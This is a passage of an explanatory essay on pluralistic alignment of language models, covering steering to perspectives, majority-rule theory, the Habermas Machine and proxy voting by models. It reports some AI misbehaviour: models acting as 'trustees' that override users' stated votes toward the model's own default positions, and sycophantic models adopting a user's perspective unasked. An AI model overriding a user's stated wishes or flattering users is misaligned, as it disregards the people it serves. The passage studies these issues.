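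Instruction tuning damaged the probabilities more than the top answers. On the World Values Survey task, it lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its average loss from 1.50 to 4.10. These losses mean that the pretrained model typically assigned a probability of about 22% to a person's actual answer, and the tuned model about 2%. For a resident with an unusual combination of views, the tuned model would assign nearly all its probability to a wrong answer.

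Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or may train them too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, but they did not test these explanations. Their method trains the pretrained model on sequences that contain a task description and many example answers in random order, and calculates the loss only on the answers. On tasks from new sources, this lowered the loss on multiple-choice questions in 14 of 15 comparisons with the pretrained models. Accuracy improved in three, fell in two and stayed about the same in ten, so the method mainly made the models' confidence more appropriate.

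The resulting models did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned ones at general tasks, and on open-ended requests they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for steering. Most users of a commercial chatbot couldn't switch models themselves, because companies often restrict access to their pretrained models.

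### Asking a panel of community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) moves the perspectives into separate models. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, each on news or social media posts with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. When a user names an attribute, each of the six models writes a comment on the question. A larger model then picks the comment that best reflects the attribute and uses it to write an answer. The larger model needs no retraining, so the method also works with commercial systems.

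In one of the two steering tests, the model received a situation paired with a value, such as autonomy, and had to decide whether the value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) reached 73.0% accuracy with the community models, compared with 65.9% with the best simpler method. The gain was larger for Llama-2-13B, from 37.7% to 52.2%.

The other test used US survey questions and groups defined by attributes such as party, religion and income. Average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 50.8% for Llama-2-13B and from 53.1% to 56.4% for ChatGPT, gains of 5.2 and 3.3 percentage points. The paper's average improvement of 8.9% is a relative figure. Gains were largest for political party, as one might expect, since all the community models learned from politically sorted media.

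This survey test counted an answer as correct if the model's most probable option was the group's most common one. It tests only for the majority position within each group, so a model could get a perfect score while giving no probability to any group's minority answers.

The modular design lets a developer add a model for a new community later. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian or African cultures reduced the average distance between the system's answers and survey results from countries in those regions by 5.2% and 6.7% respectively. The paper acknowledges the risk that someone could also add a model for a hateful community.

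### A second test, on health

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions about health, such as whether to refuse a vaccine. About four fifths of the items test steering. A classifier selected the items from existing datasets, and people who checked a sample judged about 76% of its steering items to be about health.

The benchmark includes the same kind of value test as before, and Shetty and colleagues used the community models from *Modular Pluralism*. They concluded that telling a model which value to reflect usually works better than consulting the community models. The table compares the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models with the original results.

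| Method | Llama-2-13B, original | Llama-2-13B, VITAL | ChatGPT, original | ChatGPT, VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 21.0% | 19.8% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Added instruction | 27.9% | 27.6% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| One community model, chosen in advance | 35.0% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Modular Pluralism | 52.2% | 35.1% | 73.0% | 47.0% |

Shetty and colleagues attribute the poor result to the subject, since the community models' comments often missed points that matter in health. That explanation doesn't fit the table well, because the method in the third row relies on the same community models and did about as well on health as in the original study. Only the full Modular Pluralism method scored much lower, falling to almost exactly the level of the third row.

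A difference in procedure could explain this. In the original, the larger model reads all six comments and picks the one that best reflects the named value. Shetty and colleagues describe this step as selecting the most relevant community model, which is close to choosing a model in advance. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the verdict on Modular Pluralism remains open until somebody runs both versions on the same data.

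The results show more clearly how much depends on the larger model. In both studies, ChatGPT scored about 15 to 20 points lower with a comment from one preselected community model than with the question alone, so an unsuitable comment can make a capable model perform worse. Llama-2-13B, a weaker model, benefited from the same help. Shetty and colleagues say that the two simplest methods were best for every model, but their detailed results show exceptions for the Llama-2 models on the value questions.

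They also tried replacing the trained community models with one general model playing assigned roles, such as patient or community health worker. Ten roles covered 49% of the relevant values, compared with 48% for the six trained models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) has since developed the role-based approach. *VISPA* (2026), which selects values automatically, also uses VITAL as a test.

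### What steering gives the minority

A model can be steered to a view no matter how few people share it. On the car vote, the 45% who voted no can get an answer from their own standpoint whenever they ask, without relying on a random draw. A steerable model could do the same for a view held by one resident in a hundred. Sorensen and colleagues similarly argue, on grounds of usefulness, that a model so heavily aligned to one outlook that it can't adopt another does not serve people who don't share that outlook.

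The average accuracy of steering can hide whether it works for the minority. Suppose all 100 citizens ask for an answer from their own side, and the model always complies for the 55 supporters but only 60% of the time for the 45 opponents. Its average accuracy is 82%, but all 18 failures affect opponents. A developer who claims that steering protects dissent should report accuracy for unpopular perspectives separately.

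### When the user specifies nothing

The definition constrains M(x, a), the answer to a question with an attribute, but not the answer to the question alone. If only one in five of the 45 opponents thought to name a perspective, 9 would get an answer from their own standpoint and 36 would get the default. If the default were "yes", most of the opponents whom steering was supposed to serve would still be told "yes".

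A model's default perspective is also unlikely to be neutral. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which many models' responses skewed towards the views of men, Americans, liberals, and white and wealthy people. A user with similar views may never notice that the default is a particular perspective that can be changed.

If the user hasn't specified a perspective, the developer could have the model ask for one first. That makes sense before writing a campaign letter, but it would be tiresome in ordinary conversation, and someone would have to decide which perspectives to offer. Guessing the perspective from the user's name or address is worse, because it brings back the stereotypes that naming a perspective was meant to avoid. A better approach is to combine steering with another target that sets the default, chosen according to what the model is used for. In conversation, the default could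 be an Overton answer that ends by inviting the user to pursue one of the views.

### Disagreement inside the group

A model steered to a group's perspective may represent only the group's majority. If it always answers "no" for "suburban resident", it misrepresents the 15 of 50 suburban citizens who would say "yes", just as a citywide "yes" misrepresents the 45 who would say "no". Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can hide differences among the people they describe.

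Dividing the population into smaller groups is one remedy, but it soon leaves too few respondents in each group for reliable estimates. Suppose a city surveys 1,000 residents and divides them by six age bands, two sexes and five religions. The 60 groups would average about 17 respondents each, and an estimate from 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that analysts use information from similar groups to stabilize the estimates, provided they state the assumptions behind this.

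How much disagreement a group label hides also depends on what the model is asked for. If a researcher wants a group's opinion, the model can give the full distribution of its members' opinions, as SubPOP trains models to do. If a user wants an argument, she can name a reason instead of a group. "Someone who can't manage without a car" leaves far less room for disagreement than "suburban resident", and it doesn't imply that all suburban residents think alike. If a user wants to explore a group's views, the model could give an Overton answer restricted to that group, including the suburban case for closing the centre.

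### Hearing only one's own side

A user who can choose the perspective may choose the one she already has. The resident who opposes the closure could ask every time for the view of someone who opposes it, and receive fluent arguments for her own position. If other residents did the same, the city would keep its range of views, but each resident would be less likely to encounter opposing ones.

The evidence for this worry is indirect. Sorensen and colleagues cite research finding that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, but it doesn't show how a steered chatbot affects its users' beliefs. The effect could be small if people mostly steer models for tasks such as drafting letters, where they already know their position. People also choose newspapers and friends that share their views. A developer who withheld one-sided help would be overriding a legitimate request.

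Steering can also reduce the problem. The same resident could ask for the strongest case that a parent who wants safer streets would make, and a model that represents opponents faithfully would argue the resident's side equally well to that parent. Whether people would use steering this way is an empirical question. A developer could make it more likely by having the model mention, after a one-sided answer, that it can argue the other side.

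It matters whether the user asked for a perspective or only revealed one. A model that treats a remark such as "I drive to work" as a request to take up a driver's perspective will flatter its users without being asked, and the sycophancy that Mundada and colleagues reported suggests this already happens.

Steering should not change the facts, either. In the earlier example of the six-week trial, an answer from the opponents' standpoint should not claim that traffic rose in the side streets, though it can argue that the trial was too short.

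## When one answer must be chosen: arguments for and against the majority

If a model controls a city's barriers and residents split 55–45 over whether to lower them, the city still needs a rule for turning those votes into one action. Steering the model toward each resident's preference doesn't help, because residents who share a street can't each have their own barrier. The usual arguments for majority rule start from different premises, and some that are reasonable for residents fail for simulated citizens.

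### Treating people and options alike

May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Each voter can favour either option or be indifferent, and the result can be either option or a tie. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Hansen (2009) gives, for each condition, a rule that breaks only that condition.

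| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every set of votes has exactly one result | Adopt both options if the vote is tied |
| Equality | Swapping ballots between voters changes nothing | Count one person's vote twice |
| Neutrality | If every voter switches sides, so does the result | Require two thirds for one of the options |
| Positive responsiveness | If an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, it wins | Require unanimity, and otherwise declare a tie |

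To prove this, suppose 100 citizens split 50–50 on the closure and the rule chose "yes". If everyone switched sides, neutrality would require "no". But the count would still be 50–50, and under equality only the count can matter, so the result would have to stay "yes". A 50–50 vote must therefore be a tie. If one citizen then moves from "no" to "yes", responsiveness makes "yes" the winner, and it keeps winning as more citizens move, so "yes" wins at 55–45. By neutrality, "no" would win at 45–55.

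Anyone who rejects majority rule for a yes-or-no question has to give up at least one of these conditions, and neutrality is often the easiest to do without. A two-thirds rule for closing the centre favours leaving it open, which makes sense if a mistaken closure would be hard to undo, for example because the model has sold a car park that it can't easily buy back. There is less reason for the rule if the model can reverse the closure by raising a barrier the next morning.

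A program can easily count every simulated citizen's ballot once, but this does little to guarantee equal treatment for the city's actual residents, who have a claim to it and cast none of the votes. The developer decides which profiles to draw, so the simulated ballots can still misrepresent the city. The later simulated assembly, for example, gave each profile equal odds of either party.

May's result also covers only two options. May thought pairwise votes could settle choices among more. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, in a passage Hansen quotes, that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning they contain no cycles like the one between the tram, the library and the park. Arrow added that with more than two options, many other methods also meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up points for each rank.

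These methods can disagree. Suppose 48 citizens want a full closure, 7 want a closure with exemptions for disabled drivers, and 45 want the centre to stay open. The two larger groups rank the exemptions second, and the 7 rank a full closure second. Plurality voting selects the full closure, but the exemptions would beat a full closure by 52 to 48 and an open centre by 55 to 45, and they also win on points. So "follow the majority" is a clear instruction only after someone has narrowed the question to two answers.

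### The fewest people on the losing side

On this single question, closing the centre puts 45 of the 100 citizens on the losing side, compared with 55 if it stays open. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considered a group that must pick a rule before it knows which questions will come up. A proposal passes if at least k of the n members support it. A member loses if the group rejects a proposal she supports or adopts one she opposes. Rae found that majority rule makes these losses least likely, and Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

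If the five members of a committee each vote yes or no independently and with equal probability, and three yes votes are enough to pass a proposal, the outcome matches a given member's vote 69% of the time. This falls to 63% if four yes votes are required and to 53% if all five are.

Rae's count treats every loss as equally bad because he considered differences in how strongly people feel theoretically intractable. He also noted that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted delay. Such a member has a reason to prefer a higher threshold, as the city might before selling the car park.

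The argument for following the majority concerns the residents who live with the result, so a simulated majority is relevant only if most of them are on the same side. With an error of 13 percentage points, the average in the best simulations by Lee and colleagues, a panel could report 55% support when the true figure was 42%. Following the panel would then put 58% of residents on the losing side.

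### A crowd that is probably right

The mathematician Condorcet defended majority voting on different grounds in his 1785 *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions. His jury theorem concerns how likely a majority is to find the correct answer. The modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct answer, and the voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 1.

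The earlier panel-size figures apply here if we read the true share as p, so a panel of 1,001 would be right 99.9% of the time when p is 0.55. But the theorem also implies that the same panel would be wrong 99.9% of the time if p were 0.45.

A secret ballot does not make voters independent in this sense. The Stanford entry points out that people who never influence one another may still share evidence, concepts and distractions such as heat or noise, any of which can lead them to the same mistake. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in court, where every juror sees the same evidence.

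Simulated citizens who run on one model share much more than that. The same network supplies their knowledge of the city and their ways of reasoning. In the experiments described earlier, such citizens tended to answer alike.

Suppose a model's training biases its simulated citizens towards the correct answer on 80% of questions, where each citizen is right with probability 0.7, and towards a wrong answer on the other 20%, where each is right with probability 0.3. A single citizen is then right 62% of the time. If the citizens' errors were independent, a panel of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. With the shared bias, the panel is right only 80% of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong on the questions where the bias favours a wrong answer. Adding a million more citizens would not improve this.

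Analysing the two kinds of question separately would restore independence, but the citizens would then be worse than chance on one kind. The Stanford entry describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises. It defends the claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones, but rejects the stronger claim that huge groups are infallible. In the example, accuracy also rises with group size, from 62% for one citizen to 75% for 11 and 80% for 101. A developer could try to raise the ceiling on accuracy by drawing citizens from several models, but this would work only if the models made different mistakes.

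The theorem also requires a correct answer to exist, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. There is a correct answer to whether a closure would push traffic into the side streets, but there may not be one to whether quiet streets matter more than easy access. If there isn't, p has no meaning and the 55% only measures what people want.

Some option may be best for the city as a whole, even if nobody can prove which. But a majority vote would help identify it only if voters were judging what is best for the city, and many people vote for what suits them. The later simulated assembly included an instruction to keep to a profile's biases, which is reasonable for an opinion poll, but a jury needs members who try to set their biases aside.

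### When the losers lose more

Suppose closing the centre gives each of the 55 supporters 1 unit of benefit and costs each of the 45 opponents 3 units. The total effect is

55 × 1 − 45 × 3 = −80.

The closure wins the vote but does more harm than good. With 55% support and a gain of one unit per supporter, this happens whenever each opponent loses more than 55/45, or about 1.22, units. If each opponent loses 3 units, the closure needs more than 75% support for its total benefit to exceed its total harm.

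Ghosh and Pivato (2025), in *An Incentive-Compatible Utilitarian Voting Procedure for Permanent Citizens’ Assemblies*, describe the same weakness in plurality voting, where the winner may be an option that a narrow majority mildly likes and a large minority hates. Asking people to rank the options or mark all those they approve of doesn't solve the problem, because neither method records how strongly people feel.

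The sum, like the earlier averages of utility, is valid only if a unit means the same for everyone. Measuring in money avoids that assumption. Each opponent could then pay 1.22 units into a fund that gave every supporter 1 unit to give up the plan, and would still be better off than if the closure went ahead. But how much people will pay depends on how much they have, so rich residents would count for more. Ghosh and Pivato make this objection to voting rules that use payments.

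A better option can sometimes remove the conflict. If exemptions cut each opponent's loss from 3 units to 1 and left the supporters' benefit unchanged, the total would rise from −80 to +10.

The city could ask people how strongly they feel, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. Economists have designed rules that make exaggeration expensive. In one version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people report what each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and anyone whose report changes the result pays for the harm this does to everyone else. Suppose one supporter claims a benefit of 100 units instead of 1. The total becomes +19 and the centre closes. The other 99 citizens lose 81 units in total. She must therefore pay 81 units for a benefit worth 1 to her.

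Ghosh and Pivato adapt this idea to a standing citizens' assembly that uses no money. Instead of paying a charge of this kind for her reports, a member becomes more likely to lose her seat before the next decision, in proportion to the charge. They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium if members care enough about future decisions.

Simulated citizens gain nothing by exaggerating, so a developer could ask each one to rate how much the outcome matters to them. Accurate ratings would improve on a bare vote, but these would be the model's guesses, and a census profile doesn't show, for example, who can't manage without a car.

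Majority rule can still be the best choice when nobody knows how strongly people feel. Ghosh and Pivato cite a theorem by Schmitz and Tröger (2012) about decisions between two options. If people's stakes are independent of one another and follow a symmetric distribution, majority voting gives the highest expected total welfare among rules that treat people alike and don't reward lying. The car vote probably fails the symmetry condition, since losing access to the centre could harm a disabled driver far more than quieter streets would benefit most supporters. When a developer can predict such a difference, the case for a higher threshold is strong.

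### A minority that loses every time

The Rae–Taylor result assumes that people vote independently, which leaves out lasting political camps. Suppose the city decides 20 questions by majority and each splits 55–45. If residents' opinions on the questions are unrelated, each person loses about 9 of the 20 votes, and the chance of losing all 20 is about one in nine million. If the same 45 residents are in the minority every time, they lose all 20 and everyone else loses none. People lose an average of 9 votes in both cases, so counting losers doesn't distinguish them.

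Rae noticed that a group can gain by forming such a camp. In the committee of five, three members could agree to settle each question among themselves and then vote together. Each of the three would get her way 75% of the time instead of 69%. The other two would have no influence and get their way only when they agreed with the camp, which would be half the time.

Rae doubted that this fault was particular to majority rule. A unanimity rule would let either camp block anything the other proposed, so it would protect the 45 only when they want no change.

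People accept losing a vote more easily when they may win the next one. A model trained to give the majority's answer could weaken that prospect. It keeps giving that answer until the developer retrains it, even if opinion in the city has shifted, and it may apply the answer to thousands of small decisions that nobody puts to a vote.

### Drawing lots

A lottery that gives each option a chance equal to its vote share would let the camp of 45 win about 9 of the 20 questions. Voters would also gain nothing by misstating their favourite, because the program draws one ballot at random and follows it. Ghosh and Pivato cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three or more options and no restriction on people's preferences, every method that uses neither chance nor a dictator is open to tactical voting.

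On a single question, choosing by lottery from the votes agrees with fewer people on average than following the majority, as the earlier random-draw calculation showed. A lottery also ignores strength of preference. With gains of 1 unit and losses of 3, a 55% chance of closing the centre has an expected total of −44, which is better than the −80 from following the majority but worse than the 0 from leaving the centre open.

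It also breaks May's first condition, since the same votes can produce different results. And it gives every option on the ballot, however harmful, some chance of being chosen. If 1% of voters wanted something disastrous each time, a model that made 1,000 such decisions would be expected to choose the disastrous option ten times.

The city can share decisions without leaving them to chance. Ghosh and Pivato describe a scheme in which each voter has a fixed budget of points to spread over several yes-or-no questions. Residents who depend on their cars could put most of their points on the closure and accept less influence over the library and the park. The scheme helps a persistent minority most when it feels strongly about a few questions and the majority does not.

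### Statements that represent a group

If the group needs a text rather than an action, it can adopt several statements at once. Fish and colleagues call their version of this generative social choice. According to *Habermolt* (2026), their work provides guarantees that a set of statements, called a slate, represents people's free-form opinions proportionally. For the 100 citizens, a proportional slate of five statements would give the 45 opponents about two. Because people write their own opinions, the slate could include the exemption that the ballot left out. But it would contain arguments both for and against closing the centre, so the city would still have to choose.

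Another approach is to write one statement that as many people as possible can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this approach with 5,734 participants. They named their AI system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

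Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a smaller model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeated this several times, and the participants themselves ranked the winning statements. They wrote private critiques of their favourite, the system produced revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

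The simulated votes in this procedure are predictions about people who are present and can overrule the predictions. This is much safer than simulating an assembly in which no human ever sees the question.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group, who had received some training and was promised a bonus, also wrote a group statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but its advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

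Discussion through the machine also brought people's positions closer together. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed widened by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not widen in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

### How the Habermas Machine weighted the minority

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and calculated its position on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the group's statement gave to the opinions on each side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques.

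Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority and that the revision incorporates the minority's objections to it. Participants preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, groups also ranked revisions that used the critiques higher than revisions written without them. So the statements kept their general support even with the extra weight for dissenters.

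The weight is a rough measure because a text's position correlated with its writer's own rating of the issue at only 0.64. A vague statement could also land between the two sides without expressing either side's reasons. Outside raters judged the machine's statements better than the human mediators' at capturing the majority's view, and found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's. But the human mediators received no critiques, so this comparison doesn't test the step that raised the minority's weight.

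Opinions also moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Some of this shift may be ordinary persuasion. The researchers found no link between how often a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members moved that way.

Later assessments differ mainly over whether agreement is the right goal. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), several of the original researchers describe the first statements as fair to both sides and acknowledge that the revised ones over-weight the minority. Whether that is a fault depends on the theory of fairness. If opponents of the closure have three times as much at stake as supporters, a weight of 0.36 for 29% of the group may still be too low. The researchers also warn that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce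 short, bland statements.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what to optimise and how to combine opinions already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Communications of the ACM's blog, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede part of this point, since their participants never met and so could not build such relationships.

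They reply to the worry about consensus that a group statement need not express a single view, since people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. Such statements are therefore a promising guide to what a model should say about a contested question, but a less useful guide to what it should do. Everyone in the city might endorse a statement that the centre should be quieter and that nobody should lose access to it, but that would not determine whether the model should lower the barriers.

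### Deferring to the user

Some decisions need no group answer. If a resident asks for help planning her own trip, the model can let her decide whether to drive. Deferring to the user doesn't work for the barriers, because the next user may want the opposite. The model could instead refer that decision to the city council, whose members residents can question and vote out.

Even a model with only one user needs a definition of deference. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) borrows a distinction from political theory. A delegate does what her constituents say they want, while a trustee does what she judges to be good for them.

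The researchers had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four models to vote on policies on their behalf. In the delegate condition, each model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how much the person would gain or lose from each option in the short and long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

On contested policies, putting more weight on the long term moved the votes towards the position the model gave without a profile. With GPT-4o, support for more immigration into the United States rose from 66% of the profiles to 98%, and support for a higher minimum wage rose from 65% to 95%. A trustee of this kind can therefore produce a larger majority for the model's default position than the voters did.

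Fulay and colleagues found that trustee voting had an advantage on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, because the votes moved towards the expert view. Tariffs were an exception. Fulay and colleagues count the benefits of free trade among the settled questions, yet trustee voting raised support for higher tariffs from 63% to 99% with Claude Sonnet and from 57% to 91% with Claude Haiku. A model needs better grounds than its own estimate of a user's interests to override her stated wishes, at least on contested questions.

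### Carrying out a decision without endorsing it

A model can act on the majority's view without claiming that the majority is right. The Stanford entry on jury theorems distinguishes collective beliefs from collective actions: a jury's verdict expresses a belief about guilt, while a court's ruling convicts or acquits. Civil servants often carry out policies they would have voted against. Similarly, a model can lower the barriers because 55 of 100 citizens voted for the closure, and tell any driver who asks that 45 opposed it and why.

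Near-certainty is appropriate for only one of the two tasks. Sending the "lower" command with a probability of 0.999 makes a model reliable, but answering with the same confidence that the city should close its centre misrepresents how divided people are.

A fair objection is that the same network produces the commands and the conversation. Training changes the network's weights, and the effects may spread beyond the behaviour the developer meant to change, as the side effects in Jo's small model showed. A model trained on thousands of examples of lowering the barriers might also describe the closure as the right policy. Researchers who infer a model's values from its choices, as Mazeika and colleagues do, might then find a strong preference for closing city centres.

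The training examples can reduce this risk if they show the rule along with the result. Each prompt could contain the vote count and an instruction to follow the majority, and half of the examples could reverse the count, so that a vote of 45–55 leaves the barriers up. A model that simply favoured closure would fail the reversed examples. The developer could also keep the rule out of the network by having an ordinary program count the ballots and operate the barriers, while the model only answers questions about them. This is the safer design for a yes-or-no vote, but it won't work for an agent that has to make many small choices nobody foresaw.

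Either way, the developer can test for spillover by asking the model, before and after the training, whether the city should close its centre, without mentioning the vote or the barriers. The developer would compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and check whether any arguments had disappeared from the model's longer answers. If the probability of "yes" rose from 0.55 to 0.88, training for action would have changed what the model asserts, even though nobody gave it a label for that question.
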